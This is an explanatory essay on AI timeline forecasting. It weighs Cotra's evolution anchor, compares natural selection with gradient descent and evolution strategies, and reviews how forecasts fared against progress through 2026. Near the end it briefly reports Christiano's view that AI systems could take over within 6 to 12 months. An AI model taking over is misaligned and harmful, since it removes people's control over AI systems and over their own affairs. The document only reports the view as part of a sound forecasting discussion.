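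The rate of three times a year comes from a study covering 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates six times a year, based on the computation that models need to reach the same capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes the first study as the standard one but estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Its estimate uses only the models that reached each level with the least computation, and it includes gains from further training after the main run. The higher rates fit the GPT-2 evidence much better than Cotra's does, though no constant rate can reproduce a gap that widens with scale.

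Go is harder to check, but chess offers a useful comparison. Paul Christiano, also commenting on the dialogue, compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with an engine about 20 years newer. The newer software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation Fritz used. At that rate, the computation needed halves every three and a half years, slightly slower than Cotra assumed. Newer hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a factor of 1,000. But Christiano wrote that the old algorithms basically can't reach the newer engine's standard of play by scaling up. If Go is similar, 16 times AlphaGo's computation would have been nowhere near enough in 2006.

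Both the chess and the language results suggest that better methods save more computation on harder targets. Cotra took her rate mainly from the falling amount of computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program, a task that Astral Codex Ten says was too easy to be a good guide. The evolution anchor could have the same bias, because human intelligence is a very hard target. A better method than natural selection might save far more computation there than on the simple problems where researchers can compare the two directly.

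### A range between two biological figures

In Yudkowsky's account, the computation needed to build AI falls from evolution's total toward that of one brain as people learn more. He puts the requirement at 10^43 operations in 1960 and says that gradient descent has since lowered it by ten orders of magnitude, to 10^33. He gets the ten orders of magnitude by comparing evolution's total with Cotra's estimate, so the reduction isn't independent evidence that her estimate is right.

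He describes the bottom of the range as the computation needed to run one brain, which is a rate. To get a total, we can use the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP instead. The progress so far is then

(43 − 33) / (43 − 24) = 10/19

or slightly more than half of the distance on a logarithmic scale.

In another comment, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Cotra's framework already works like this. Her anchors span the same range, but she treats them as competing hypotheses about how much computation 2020 methods would need. In Yudkowsky's version, both biological figures stay fixed while the computation required moves between them, and a single discovery can change it greatly. Kokotajlo thought her framework was worth keeping even without its biological figures, which he replaced with his own probabilities for each order of magnitude.

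Yudkowsky advises against using the range to extrapolate a date. Some researchers may already know how to get further down the range without having told anyone, and there is a lot of money to be made by doing so. Ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2020 is a factor of ten every six years, and at that rate the remaining nine would take another 54 years. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, they would take 19 years.

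He doesn't think the bottom of the range is a true minimum either. He prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. But progress might stall well above 10^24 FLOP, since that figure leaves out whatever a newborn's brain already has in place. A large training run in 2026 uses about 100 times as much computation as the bottom of the range. Whether that is enough depends largely on how much more efficiently gradient descent searches than natural selection did.

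## Evolutionary search compared with gradient descent

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a design through many small changes, but natural selection yields far less information per trial. A nematode performs at least 10^10 FLOP in its lifetime, and the result of that trial is its number of surviving offspring. Even if that number could be anything from 0 to 255, it would carry at most eight bits of information, and luck determines much of it. It doesn't show which of the worm's genes helped or what would have worked better.

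Gradient descent starts from a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. After running the network on a batch of text, the training program works backwards through the calculation to find how a slight change in each parameter (each of the network's adjustable numbers) would affect the loss. This is called backpropagation, and it takes about twice as much computation as running the network. A network with a billion parameters therefore gets a billion numbers, known together as the gradient, for about the price of three runs. The program then adjusts every parameter at once:

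new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The gradient is noisy too, because it depends on which text was in the batch. But it shows which way to adjust each parameter, while an offspring count gives only a single score for the whole animal.

### Finding a direction from scores alone

Suppose a program can run a network and measure its loss but can't backpropagate. If it changes the parameters slightly, the loss changes by about the sum of each parameter's gradient times its change. Each trial therefore gives one equation in d unknown gradients, where d is the number of parameters, so solving for all of them takes d trials.

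A program can also make a rough estimate from fewer trials. It picks a random direction z by choosing +1 or −1 for each parameter, measures how fast the loss changes in that direction, and multiplies the result by z. If g is the true gradient, the estimate for parameter k is

estimate for k = g_k + the sum of g_j × z_j × z_k over every other parameter j

The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference from the other parameters, which all changed at the same time. The interference averages to zero, but its variance is the sum of the other parameters' squared gradients. Adding this up over all d parameters and averaging the estimate over n random directions gives

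squared error / squared length of the gradient = (d − 1) / n

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) use this result in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* to explain why training from scores gets harder as networks grow. To keep the error constant, the number of trials must grow in proportion to the number of parameters, d. Each trial also takes more computation in a larger network, so the computation per step grows as d². They checked the formula on a model made of four equal networks. Scoring each network separately, instead of giving all four a single combined score, should cut the error by a factor of 4.00, and they measured 4.02.

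A poor estimate of the gradient can still be useful if the program takes small steps. If the loss curves equally in every direction and there are d parameters, the best step from n random directions makes about n/(n + d) as much progress as the best gradient step. Using more directions improves each step but takes proportionally more trials, so as long as n is much smaller than d, the program needs roughly d trials to match the progress of one gradient step.

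This penalty is much smaller if most directions barely affect the loss, because random movement in those directions does no harm. If the loss curves in only r directions, r roughly replaces d, the number of parameters. A billion-parameter network with a thousand such directions would need about a thousand trials, instead of a billion, to match one gradient step.

Natural selection also adjusts the genome, which has about three billion letters in humans, far fewer than the 10^14 or more synapses in a human brain. Many of the genome's letters have little effect, and sexual reproduction lets a population test many mutations at once. Using the number of synapses to estimate how much less efficient selection is than gradient descent would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference.

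### Training a network from nothing

Engineers have tested this kind of search with evolution strategies, in which a program makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the original towards the alterations that scored well. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues applied the method to deep networks and roughly matched reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on games and simulated control tasks, but needed more trials. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) says that this work used 10,000 copies at a time, but *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440. Another group found in 2017 that, with enough copies, evolution strategies could approach the performance of gradient descent on a network with about three million parameters.

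Sarkar and colleagues used evolutionary search to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576 copies. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, while a transformer trained by gradient descent on the same number of text sequences per step reached 3.58. But the evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

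The comparison isn't clean, because the evolved network was a recurrent design that used only 8-bit integers, and the transformer used a very plain form of gradient descent. Also, the factor of 180 is in GPU-hours, and the gap in operations was probably larger. Each evolutionary step ran a million copies for 100 characters each, or about 10^8 characters. The transformer processed 16 sequences per step. If it also took 100 characters from each, and backpropagation tripled the work, each step was equivalent to running the network on about 5,000 characters. For networks of similar size, an evolutionary step would then have used about 20,000 times as many operations. GPUs are inefficient on batches as small as the transformer's, which could explain why the gap in GPU-hours was smaller.

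Chaubard and colleagues also trained language models from scratch using scores for nearly all of the parameters. With about 8.4 million parameters and 150 GPU-hours, a single network reached an error of 2.00 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits) with 64 random directions per step, 2.11 with 256 and 2.00 with 1,024. Using 16 times as many directions made no difference because the network completed fewer steps in the same GPU time. Splitting the model into two networks that learned separately lowered the error to 1.76, mostly because each search covered fewer parameters and each step ran faster. The project took about 80,000 GPU-hours, and all of its models were far smaller than a modern language model.

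Sarkar and colleagues also proved that the average update approaches the true gradient as networks grow, if the random alterations shrink fast enough. This average is over infinitely many copies, so the result doesn't reduce the number of copies needed for a good estimate.

### Improving a network that already works

Evolution strategies do much better at fine-tuning, which means adjusting an already trained network. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. They used only 30 altered copies of the model per step and gave every method the same number of practice answers.

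| Model | Accuracy before | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Sarkar and colleagues found a similar advantage when they gave both methods the same hardware and time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% accuracy on Countdown with evolution strategies and 23% with reinforcement learning.

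These results don't contradict the formula, because reinforcement learning also depends on scores here. Backpropagation can show how to make a particular answer more likely, but only the score shows whether that would be an improvement. Gradient descent's large advantage comes from having a detailed target, such as the correct next word at every position in a text. Most of that advantage would disappear if an AI system had to learn to run a business from yearly profit alone.

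It is still surprising that 30 copies are enough for billions of parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model learning Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. By the formula, each update moves the network about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. Partway through training, all 30 copies scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Some copies scored less badly than others, and averaging them according to their scores gave a direction that improved the model.

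Using more than about 30 copies gave no further improvement per step, which fits the idea that the trained model is nearly flat in most directions. When Dailey and colleagues instead took a small step towards only the best of the 30 copies, the model learned more slowly. Natural selection doesn't move a parent towards the average of its better offspring. If every mutant is worse than its parent, the unmutated offspring out-reproduce the mutants. Evolution strategies therefore probably make search by scores look more efficient than natural selection was.

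Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, halved the number of trials by using one per random direction where Sarkar and colleagues had used two. In fourteen fine-tuning tests at equal running time, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, their version did significantly better in eleven and significantly worse in none. But the number of trials still grows with the number of parameters in the same way.

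None of the fine-tuning results shows that evolutionary search could produce the original trained network with little computation. When Sarkar and colleagues trained networks from scratch, a population of two did much worse than larger ones, though other researchers have used similarly small populations for fine-tuning. For most of its history, natural selection also modified animals that already worked, so some of its later progress may have been more like fine-tuning. But it had to produce those animals too, and Cotra's total includes that computation.

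These results give a very rough idea of how much less computation engineers might need than evolution used. If natural selection needed 20,000 times as much computation as gradient descent, the gap estimated above for a small language model, then 10^41 FLOP would fall to 5 × 10^36. If the ratio were three billion, the number of letters in the genome, the total would fall to about 3 × 10^31, close to Cotra's estimate for short horizons. Both figures assume that engineers have a loss that gradient descent can use and that captures what selection rewarded. Nobody has such a loss for survival and reproduction, so engineers would have to train on something else.

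### Cutting the evolution anchor's weight to 3%

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn adapted Cotra's model and lowered the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. His reasons were that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and that engineers can skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into AI systems.

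Both reasons count against Cotra's assumption that engineers will search about as efficiently as natural selection did. But Hobbhahn didn't derive the 3% from a measured difference in efficiency, and Ahuja and Schmidt list this effect as unquantified. Hobbhahn also gave 5% in a separate set of weights meant to reflect considerations outside the model.

The change lowers the chance that AI needs more than 10^41 FLOP only from 15% to 11.5%, counting half of the evolution anchor's weight plus 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Hobbhahn's weights for the six anchors add up to 90%, as Cotra's do, so he apparently kept her 10%. Someone convinced that gradient descent is far more efficient than evolution should probably lower that 10% as well, unless they expect an obstacle unrelated to search.

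### What language models inherit from people

Hobbhahn's second reason is especially important for language models, because they learn from human writing. Evolved brains produced that writing, and it records much of what people have discovered over thousands of years. A language model can learn a geometry proof without rediscovering geometry or repeating the evolution of brains that could discover it. Large training runs in 2026 use only about 10^26 FLOP, but producing intelligence from nothing might take more.

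Part of this inherited computation, the work of writing the training text, is easy to estimate. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If people wrote the text at one token per second, with brains running at 10^15 FLOP/s, writing it took 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is more than 2,000 times the training computation, and it excludes the writers' education, their research and the evolution of their brains.

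Engineers already have the text that humans wrote, so a forecast doesn't need to include the computation that went into producing it. However, the success of language models is not evidence that evolution was wasteful. The models may need less computation partly because they learn from what evolution and human culture had already produced.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He considers it a practical way to reach a starting point for reinforcement learning, with some knowledge and intelligence already built in. Evolution gives animals their starting point. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, before it has had time to learn how by trial and error.

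In the early years of OpenAI, Karpathy worked on a project to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents acted at random and received too few rewards to learn anything. He now thinks the project was far too early, because it first needed a language model, which modern computer-using agents have. This is one researcher's recollection, but it fits the experiments with evolution strategies, in which scores were much more useful for adjusting a trained network than for creating one.

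### How much a genome can store

Patel objected that evolution and pretraining produce different things. Pretraining sets the strength of every connection in a network. Evolution has to pass everything through DNA, which Patel put at three gigabytes, too little to describe every synapse in a brain. He concluded that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, and not really the knowledge itself.

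The genome is even smaller than Patel said, because each letter takes two bits to store, not a byte. Its 6 × 10^9 bits come to about 0.75 gigabytes. Storing even one bit per synapse for a brain with 10^14 synapses would take over 16,000 times as much space. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing and adjusting connections, and experience must supply much of the detail.

The human genome's small size doesn't rule out a good deal of innate knowledge. Its 0.75 gigabytes could hold the text of about a thousand novels, and a few short rules can produce a lot of wiring. A zebra's legs and balance have to work almost immediately after birth, so its genes must specify quite a lot about running. Patel's argument is convincing against the idea that the genome lists every connection, but much weaker against the idea that it encodes useful instincts.

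The genome's small size limits how much information evolution could store in it, but not how much computation it took to find that information. For example, you can write down a 41-digit combination in about 136 bits, but finding it by trial could take 10^41 guesses.

Dividing each process's computation by the most information its product could hold shows how different they are. Llama's capacity assumes 16 bits per parameter.

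| | Human genome | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used | 10^41 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Maximum information stored | 6 × 10^9 bits | 10^12 bits |
| FLOP per bit | 2 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^12 |

Evolution used about 3 × 10^18 times as much computation per bit as Llama's training did. This ratio doesn't measure how much better gradient descent is, because the first column counts the brains of every animal that ever lived toward the human genome. The bits also aren't equally hard to obtain, since many of Llama's record facts that people had already written down, while evolution had to discover everything in the genome by trial and error.

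Karpathy largely accepted Patel's point about the genome, but argued that pretraining produces more than knowledge. As a model learns to continue patterns in text, it develops procedures for solving new problems from a few examples in its input. Karpathy would like to keep these procedures and remove much of the memorised knowledge, which he suspects holds models back. If he is right, pretraining on human text gives language models some of the learning ability that evolution gave people.

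Language models have so far needed far more text than any person could read. At one token per second, reading Llama 3's training data would take about 480,000 years. Engineers have mostly used more data to make up for lacking whatever evolution found that lets a child learn from so little. That works where people have left plenty of records, or where a computer can generate and check its own practice problems. A better learning algorithm could matter much more for skills that take months of real experience to test, but neither the amount of training text nor the size of the genome shows how much computation it would take to find one.

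## From a compute figure to a date

A forecaster who has settled on a number of FLOP still has to work out when anybody could afford it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky pictures AI arriving when a rising line, the hardware people have, touches a falling line, the hardware they need. He doubted that anyone could draw the falling line. Cotra drew both, and for each year she checked whether

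budget × FLOP per dollar ≥ requirement with 2020 methods / gain from better algorithms

For each year, Cotra compared the largest training run that somebody would pay for with the computation needed to train a transformative AI using that year's methods. Because she was unsure how much computation would be needed, she got a probability for each year that the run would be large enough, instead of a single date.

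### Cotra's settings

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years and to level off after falling by a factor of a million. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the budget for the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based that limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

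Cotra gave each anchor a rate of algorithmic progress and a limit on the total. The evolution anchor's requirement halves every two years, from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to a floor of 10^36 in about 2053. The medium-horizon requirement also halves every two years but falls by only three orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31. The lifetime anchor's requirement halves every 3.5 years and falls by at most two orders of magnitude.

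The full model gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a median of 2090 for her more conservative settings and 2040 for her more aggressive ones.

Yudkowsky noticed that Cotra's estimate of 2050 was exactly thirty years after the report. He cited Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future, and suspected that being able to adjust the rate of algorithmic progress had helped Cotra arrive at such a conventional answer.

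### The crossing without limits

To see how much the rates matter, we can combine them into a single growth rate for effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base year. Tom Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Evolution's 10^41 is 17.5 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes

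years = 17.5 / log10(g)

Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to give g = 2.6. In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that she and Davidson expected 3.6 and that Epoch AI later measured 10.7. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which also uses Epoch AI's data, gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model and 12 for the measured rate.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years from GPT-3 to 10^41 | Date |
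|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times (Cotra's settings after 2025) | 42 | 2062 |
| 3.6 times (expected, according to Alexander) | 31 | 2051 |
| 10.7 times (measured, according to Alexander) | 17 | 2037 |
| 12 times (measured, according to Crox) | 16 | 2036 |

Alexander's 3.6 may be a slip, because his post gives the same number for the measured growth of physical computation alone. Either way, the faster growth brings the date forward by at least 14 years, even with the same estimate of what evolution computed.

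The 2037 date is not realistic, though. It requires physical computation to keep growing 3.6-fold a year, so that the largest training run reaches 9 × 10^32 FLOP. At the efficiency of an H100 chip, that run would use about as much energy as the world now uses in a year. Algorithms would also have to improve by eight orders of magnitude, three more than Cotra allowed for this anchor.

### Applying the limits

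Under Cotra's limits, better algorithms can cover five of the 17.5 orders of magnitude and cheaper computation can cover six, so larger budgets have to cover the remaining 6.5. At her 2020 price for computation, GPT-3's training run cost about $3 million, so the budget would have to reach $10 trillion. For that to be only 1% of the largest economy's annual output, the output would have to be $1,000 trillion, 48 times that of the United States in 2020. At 3% growth, the US economy would take about 130 years to get that large.

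The next table shows both lines over time for the medium-horizon and evolution anchors. It assumes the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025 and the economy that sets the budget limit produces $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Medium-horizon requirement | Evolution requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^40 |
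| 2040 | 3 × 10^19 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 | 10^38 |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^20 | $510 billion | 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^36 |
| 2070 | 10^23 | $920 billion | 9 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 10^36 |
| 2100 | 10^23 | $2.2 trillion | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^31 | 10^36 |

The medium-horizon lines cross in about 2044. The median for Cotra's whole model is later because she put more of the remaining weight on larger requirements than on smaller ones.

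The largest affordable training run doesn't reach the evolution requirement this century, but by 2100 it is within a factor of five. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so Karnofsky could easily be right to expect the run to reach the requirement by then.

Once the trends flatten, the date becomes very sensitive to the inputs. After 2070 only economic growth raises the affordable amount of computation, and at 3% a year a tenfold increase takes 78 years. Cotra (2022) reported in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that a dollar in 2020 already bought almost ten times as many FLOP as she had assumed. If the price limit shifts by the same factor, the evolution anchor becomes affordable in the 2070s instead of around 2150.

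### Why hardware alone can't reach the total

An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would take 7 × 10^28 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year for all purposes, so the computation would need roughly 120 million years of the world's energy use. Even all the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take about 17,500 years to supply that much energy.

More efficient chips would greatly reduce the energy needed, but not by enough. If each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, as Erdil assumed, Landauer's limit at room temperature gives a minimum of 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 joules for 10^41 FLOP, or 50 to 500 years of the world's energy use. Only a computer that avoided erasing information could use less energy, and nobody has built one that could train a large model.

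Energy also makes Cotra's price limit look ambitious. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity for an H100 to perform about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Even if chips were free, they would have to be about 2,000 times as efficient to reach 10^23 FLOP per dollar. This is physically possible, but a run of 10^36 FLOP, the evolution anchor's floor, would still use more than half the energy the world now uses in a year on such chips.

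The cost of chip factories may slow the price trend sooner. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. In 2020, a TSMC factory cost $17 billion and world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost 1% of world output in the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080.

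The blogger Nostalgebraist made a more general criticism, which Alexander discusses in his retrospective. Nostalgebraist thought Cotra's model added little to its assumption that Moore's law will continue indefinitely. If it does, any amount of computation eventually becomes affordable, even enough to simulate 500 million years of multicellular evolution. Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, like the absence of a meteor strike, and that AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

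Alexander's reply is fairly convincing for the smaller anchors. In the table, the affordable amount of computation reaches the medium-horizon requirement after prices have fallen by about three orders of magnitude. For the evolution anchor, the affordable amount is still too small after prices have fallen by the full six. Any date based on that anchor depends heavily on how long computation keeps getting cheaper, so Nostalgebraist's criticism is largely right in that case.

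### How the forecasts changed

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from her earlier 15%), and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but she now thought automating most machine learning research would be enough. If AI developers worked ten times as fast, ten years of remaining work would take one. She had expected long training horizons mainly because she thought the AI would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and an AI that automates research might not need to. She also said that she "didn't put very much thought into" her original trends for algorithms, prices and spending.

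In the other direction, she was surprised that companies hadn't found more commercial uses for language models. She also suspected she was updating too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier views look less reasonable. None of her reasons was a new estimate of the computation evolution used.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) keeps Cotra's general approach but lets AI speed up the research that improves chips and algorithms. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. His earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, reports Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

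Crox made two changes to Davidson's model in 2025 and reported the effect of each. The first, using Epoch AI's measurements of growth in effective compute, moved the model's estimate of when AI could do all the work in the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

Crox also lowered the requirement, which Davidson had put at 10^36 effective FLOP. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six more orders of magnitude, which gave a requirement of 2 × 10^32. The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. When he allowed for slower growth in spending and for a range of assumptions, his average was 2030. The 2.5% estimate is the weakest input, and Crox acknowledges that it is hard to support with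 data.

In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander attributes Cotra's late dates mainly to her assumption that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when they actually became about three times as efficient each year. The image-recognition study she relied on found that the computation needed for its task fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but nobody had a transformative AI to optimise. Keeping the 16-month figure would have meant a 1.7-fold improvement each year, correcting only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale.

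He also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox reports that those numbers bring the date forward only to late 2034. Much of the remaining change comes from cutting the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating how much computation human-level AI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Crox's results suggest that the requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rates, so Alexander probably blames the anchors too little.

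Errors in the compute requirement matter less when growth is fast. An error of one order of magnitude moves the date by 2.4 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, but by only one year if it grows by a factor of 10.7. Covering the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors would take 31 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one, provided that growth doesn't run into any limits.

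Alexander also credits Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra used single fixed values for the trends in prices and algorithms. With a range of possible rates, she would have given a higher probability to AI arriving soon. Her model gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that was the median forecast at the time of the retrospective. In a December 2023 note added to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn put his own median at 2030 or earlier.

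### The record by December 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures for the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. 10^26 is about 300 times the number of operations used to train GPT-3, and 15 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's total for evolution.

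A 300-fold increase in six years averages about 2.6-fold a year, slower than the 3.6-fold Alexander gives for physical computation. Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If models used less computation than outsiders thought, algorithms must have improved faster than outsiders estimated.

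Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so comparing them with current models means converting 10^26 FLOP into the equivalent with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, the equivalent is 7 × 10^28 FLOP. At Epoch AI's higher estimate of six times a year, it is 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Both figures are above Cotra's central estimate for the lifetime anchor and below the one for short horizons. Evolution's total is still 10 to 12 orders of magnitude higher.

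METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their abilities by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would reach a working month of 160 hours around August 2027.

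Cotra, who now works at METR, has had trouble forecasting this measure. In January 2026, when the longest horizon METR had reported was just under five hours, she predicted on her website Planned Obsolescence that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure is much closer to her January forecast, although the comparison is imperfect because the tasks changed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* then returned to her prediction that AI wouldn't write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal that year. She thought AI had probably already proved it wrong.

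Most other forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mainly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

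The newest forecasts still use effective compute, but they estimate the requirement from what AI systems can already do. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, originally relied on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate until the speed-up is large enough.

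Their dates have also moved quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. METR puts the range at 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast depends on a very uncertain estimate.

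In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects other reactions to METR's estimate. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also reports that there are many sceptics.

Some much older forecasts now look better than Cotra's. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s, based on the number of operations a brain performs each second. They may have been lucky, because they left out the computation needed for training. Moravec used the same method, and in 1999 he moved his date from 2010 to 2040.

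### What is left of the median and the bound

The forecasts for 2027 could be wrong, and AI has not yet had an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. But suppose they are right, and the requirement is at most 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods. A forecaster with a median of 10^41 FLOP and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude would have given a requirement that low only a 4% chance. With a standard deviation of ten orders of magnitude, the chance would have been 18%.

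Even without those forecasts, the median reading looks doubtful. By the conversions above, five to seven orders of magnitude more effective compute brought language models from GPT-3 to doing software tasks that take a person more than a day. If 10^41 were the right median, there would be an even chance that transformative AI needs at least ten more orders of magnitude.

The record is consistent with evolution's total as an upper bound, but it is a weak test of that bound because current models learn from human writing. The bound was once useful for arguing that AI was likely sometime this century, but it can't help anyone choose between 2027 and 2040, because nobody will be able to afford 10^41 FLOP in either year.

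An upper bound would fail if the method stopped improving before it reached human ability. In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT architecture would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4 yet, so he was also guessing about that model's abilities.

Language models have improved far beyond that level, but nobody has tested his exact guess. It was about a network with about 300 trillion parameters and no important changes in method, and developers have changed their methods a great deal. Since 2024, for example, they have improved results by letting models reason at length before answering. Alexander considers that a real change, but too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

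Yudkowsky had also said that even a fairly small shift within deep learning would ruin Cotra's calculation if it cut the computation needed by more than half every two years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed falls by almost nine-tenths in two years.
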